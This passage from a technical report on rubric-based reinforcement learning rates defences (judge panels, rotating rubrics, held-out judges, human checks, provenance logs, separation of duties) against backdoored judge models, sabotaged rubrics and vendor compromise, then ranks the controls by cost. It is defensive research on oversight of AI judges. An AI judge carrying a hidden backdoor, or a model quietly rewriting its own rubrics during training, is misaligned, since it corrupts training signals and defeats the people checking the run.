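In the next table, *measured* means an experiment tested the design against the same kind of fault, though not necessarily in a full training run. *Reasoned* means the entry rests on arithmetic or on what each person or model could do. *Unknown* means neither experiments nor reasoning are enough to predict the result.

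| Design | Backdoored judge | Altered rubric | One vendor for both | Reviewers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three model families | Reduces its influence (reasoned) | Recovers 0.1 to 3.7 points of accuracy (measured) | Outvotes the judge but not the rubric (reasoned) | No effect (reasoned) |
| Rotating rubrics | No effect (reasoned) | Reduces its influence (reasoned) | Reduces its influence if another firm writes some rubrics (reasoned) | No effect (reasoned) |
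| Held-out judges with the training rubric | Detect triggers that appear in the sample (reasoned) | Miss it (reasoned) | Detect bad judging only (reasoned) | May share the reviewers' errors (unknown) |
| Held-out judges with another rubric or none | May detect an effect on quality (unknown) | Detect some accidental flaws (measured), deliberate ones less certain (unknown) | Detect some faults if the rubric is independent (reasoned) | May share the reviewers' errors (unknown) |
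| Human spot checks | Detect common triggers (reasoned) | May detect it without the rubric (unknown) | May detect it if reviewers are independent (unknown) | Need test items or supervision (reasoned) |
| Provenance records | Identify affected runs (reasoned) | Identify affected rubrics and runs (reasoned) | Show deliveries but not the vendor's edits (reasoned) | Identify checks to repeat (reasoned) |
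| Separation of duties | Does not stop a dishonest operator (reasoned) | Reading alone may fail (measured), reviewing changed decisions is untested (unknown) | Missing until another party takes over one part (reasoned) | Helps if a second firm repeats some checks (reasoned) |

Only three entries contain a measurement, and all three concern rubrics. The one for accidental flaws comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judging with and without the rubric, and the other two come from Ding and colleagues. None comes from reinforcement learning with a deliberately sabotaged rubric or judge.

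### What to add first

A team with little money should start with controls that are cheap and hard to add later. The costs below are for the 10,000-prompt run and are in addition to the cost of one GPT-6 Luna judge.

| Order | Control | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the rubrics before training and keep a basic log (8 hours) | $960 | $960 |
| 2 | Use frontier judges to choose a training judge and check 2% of responses | $323 | $1,283 |
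| 3 | Add two cheap judges from other families | $776 | $2,059 |
| 4 | Have experts check 100 responses without the rubric | $2,833 | $4,892 |
| 5 | Have a second person approve rubric changes | $6,000 | $10,892 |
| 6 | Buy 300 held-out rubrics from a second firm and use them | $25,731 | $36,623 |

The log comes first because nobody can reliably reconstruct a missing history after a failure. A basic version can store the rubrics' hashes, the judge's name and votes, and regular checkpoints. Signatures and permissions are more elaborate and can be added later.

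The second step includes $77 for the frontier judges to grade 1,000 responses before training, so the team can compare cheap judges with them. In a similar test, Mahmoud and colleagues found large differences between judges that model size did not predict. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the frontier judges on about 90% of criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, agreed on only 62% for medical prompts and 68% for science, and wrongly credited about a third of all criteria.

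The first three steps together cost about as much as 12 hours of expert time. The third costs little but may not help, because a weak judge can make a panel worse. In Kohli's nine-judge panel, removing any one of six judges made the vote more accurate. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilized after about 200 items, so a team that later expands its human checks could use the first 200 checked items to decide whether to keep the extra judges.

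One hundred human checks have a 95% chance of including at least one response with a problem that affects 3% of responses, which is enough to look for common bad habits but not rare triggers. Approval of rubric changes comes fifth because a team that has fixed its rubrics has few to approve during training. The $6,000 cost is for a team that changes 2% of its rubrics.

Some circumstances would change this order:

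- If one vendor supplies both the rubrics and the judge, the team should run its own judge from the start and buy the second firm's rubrics before adding more judges. It could begin with 50 rubrics for $4,250.
- If the judge's weights come from an unfamiliar source, the other two judges should come before the 2% check. Replacing the suspect judge might be simpler still.
- If the main worry is honest judging errors, a single frontier judge may be better than three cheap ones. Gemini 4 Argon costs $1,408 more than the cheap panel for this run, although its developer would then control every verdict.
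- If bad answers could injure someone, expert checks should come directly after the log and concentrate on the most dangerous subjects, with a smaller random sample of the rest.
- If a model rewrites the rubrics during training, the team cannot fix them in advance or review every change. It should limit what the model can edit and put more of its budget into checks without the rubric.
- If many prompts have answers that a program can check, the team should use those answers before paying for more judges.
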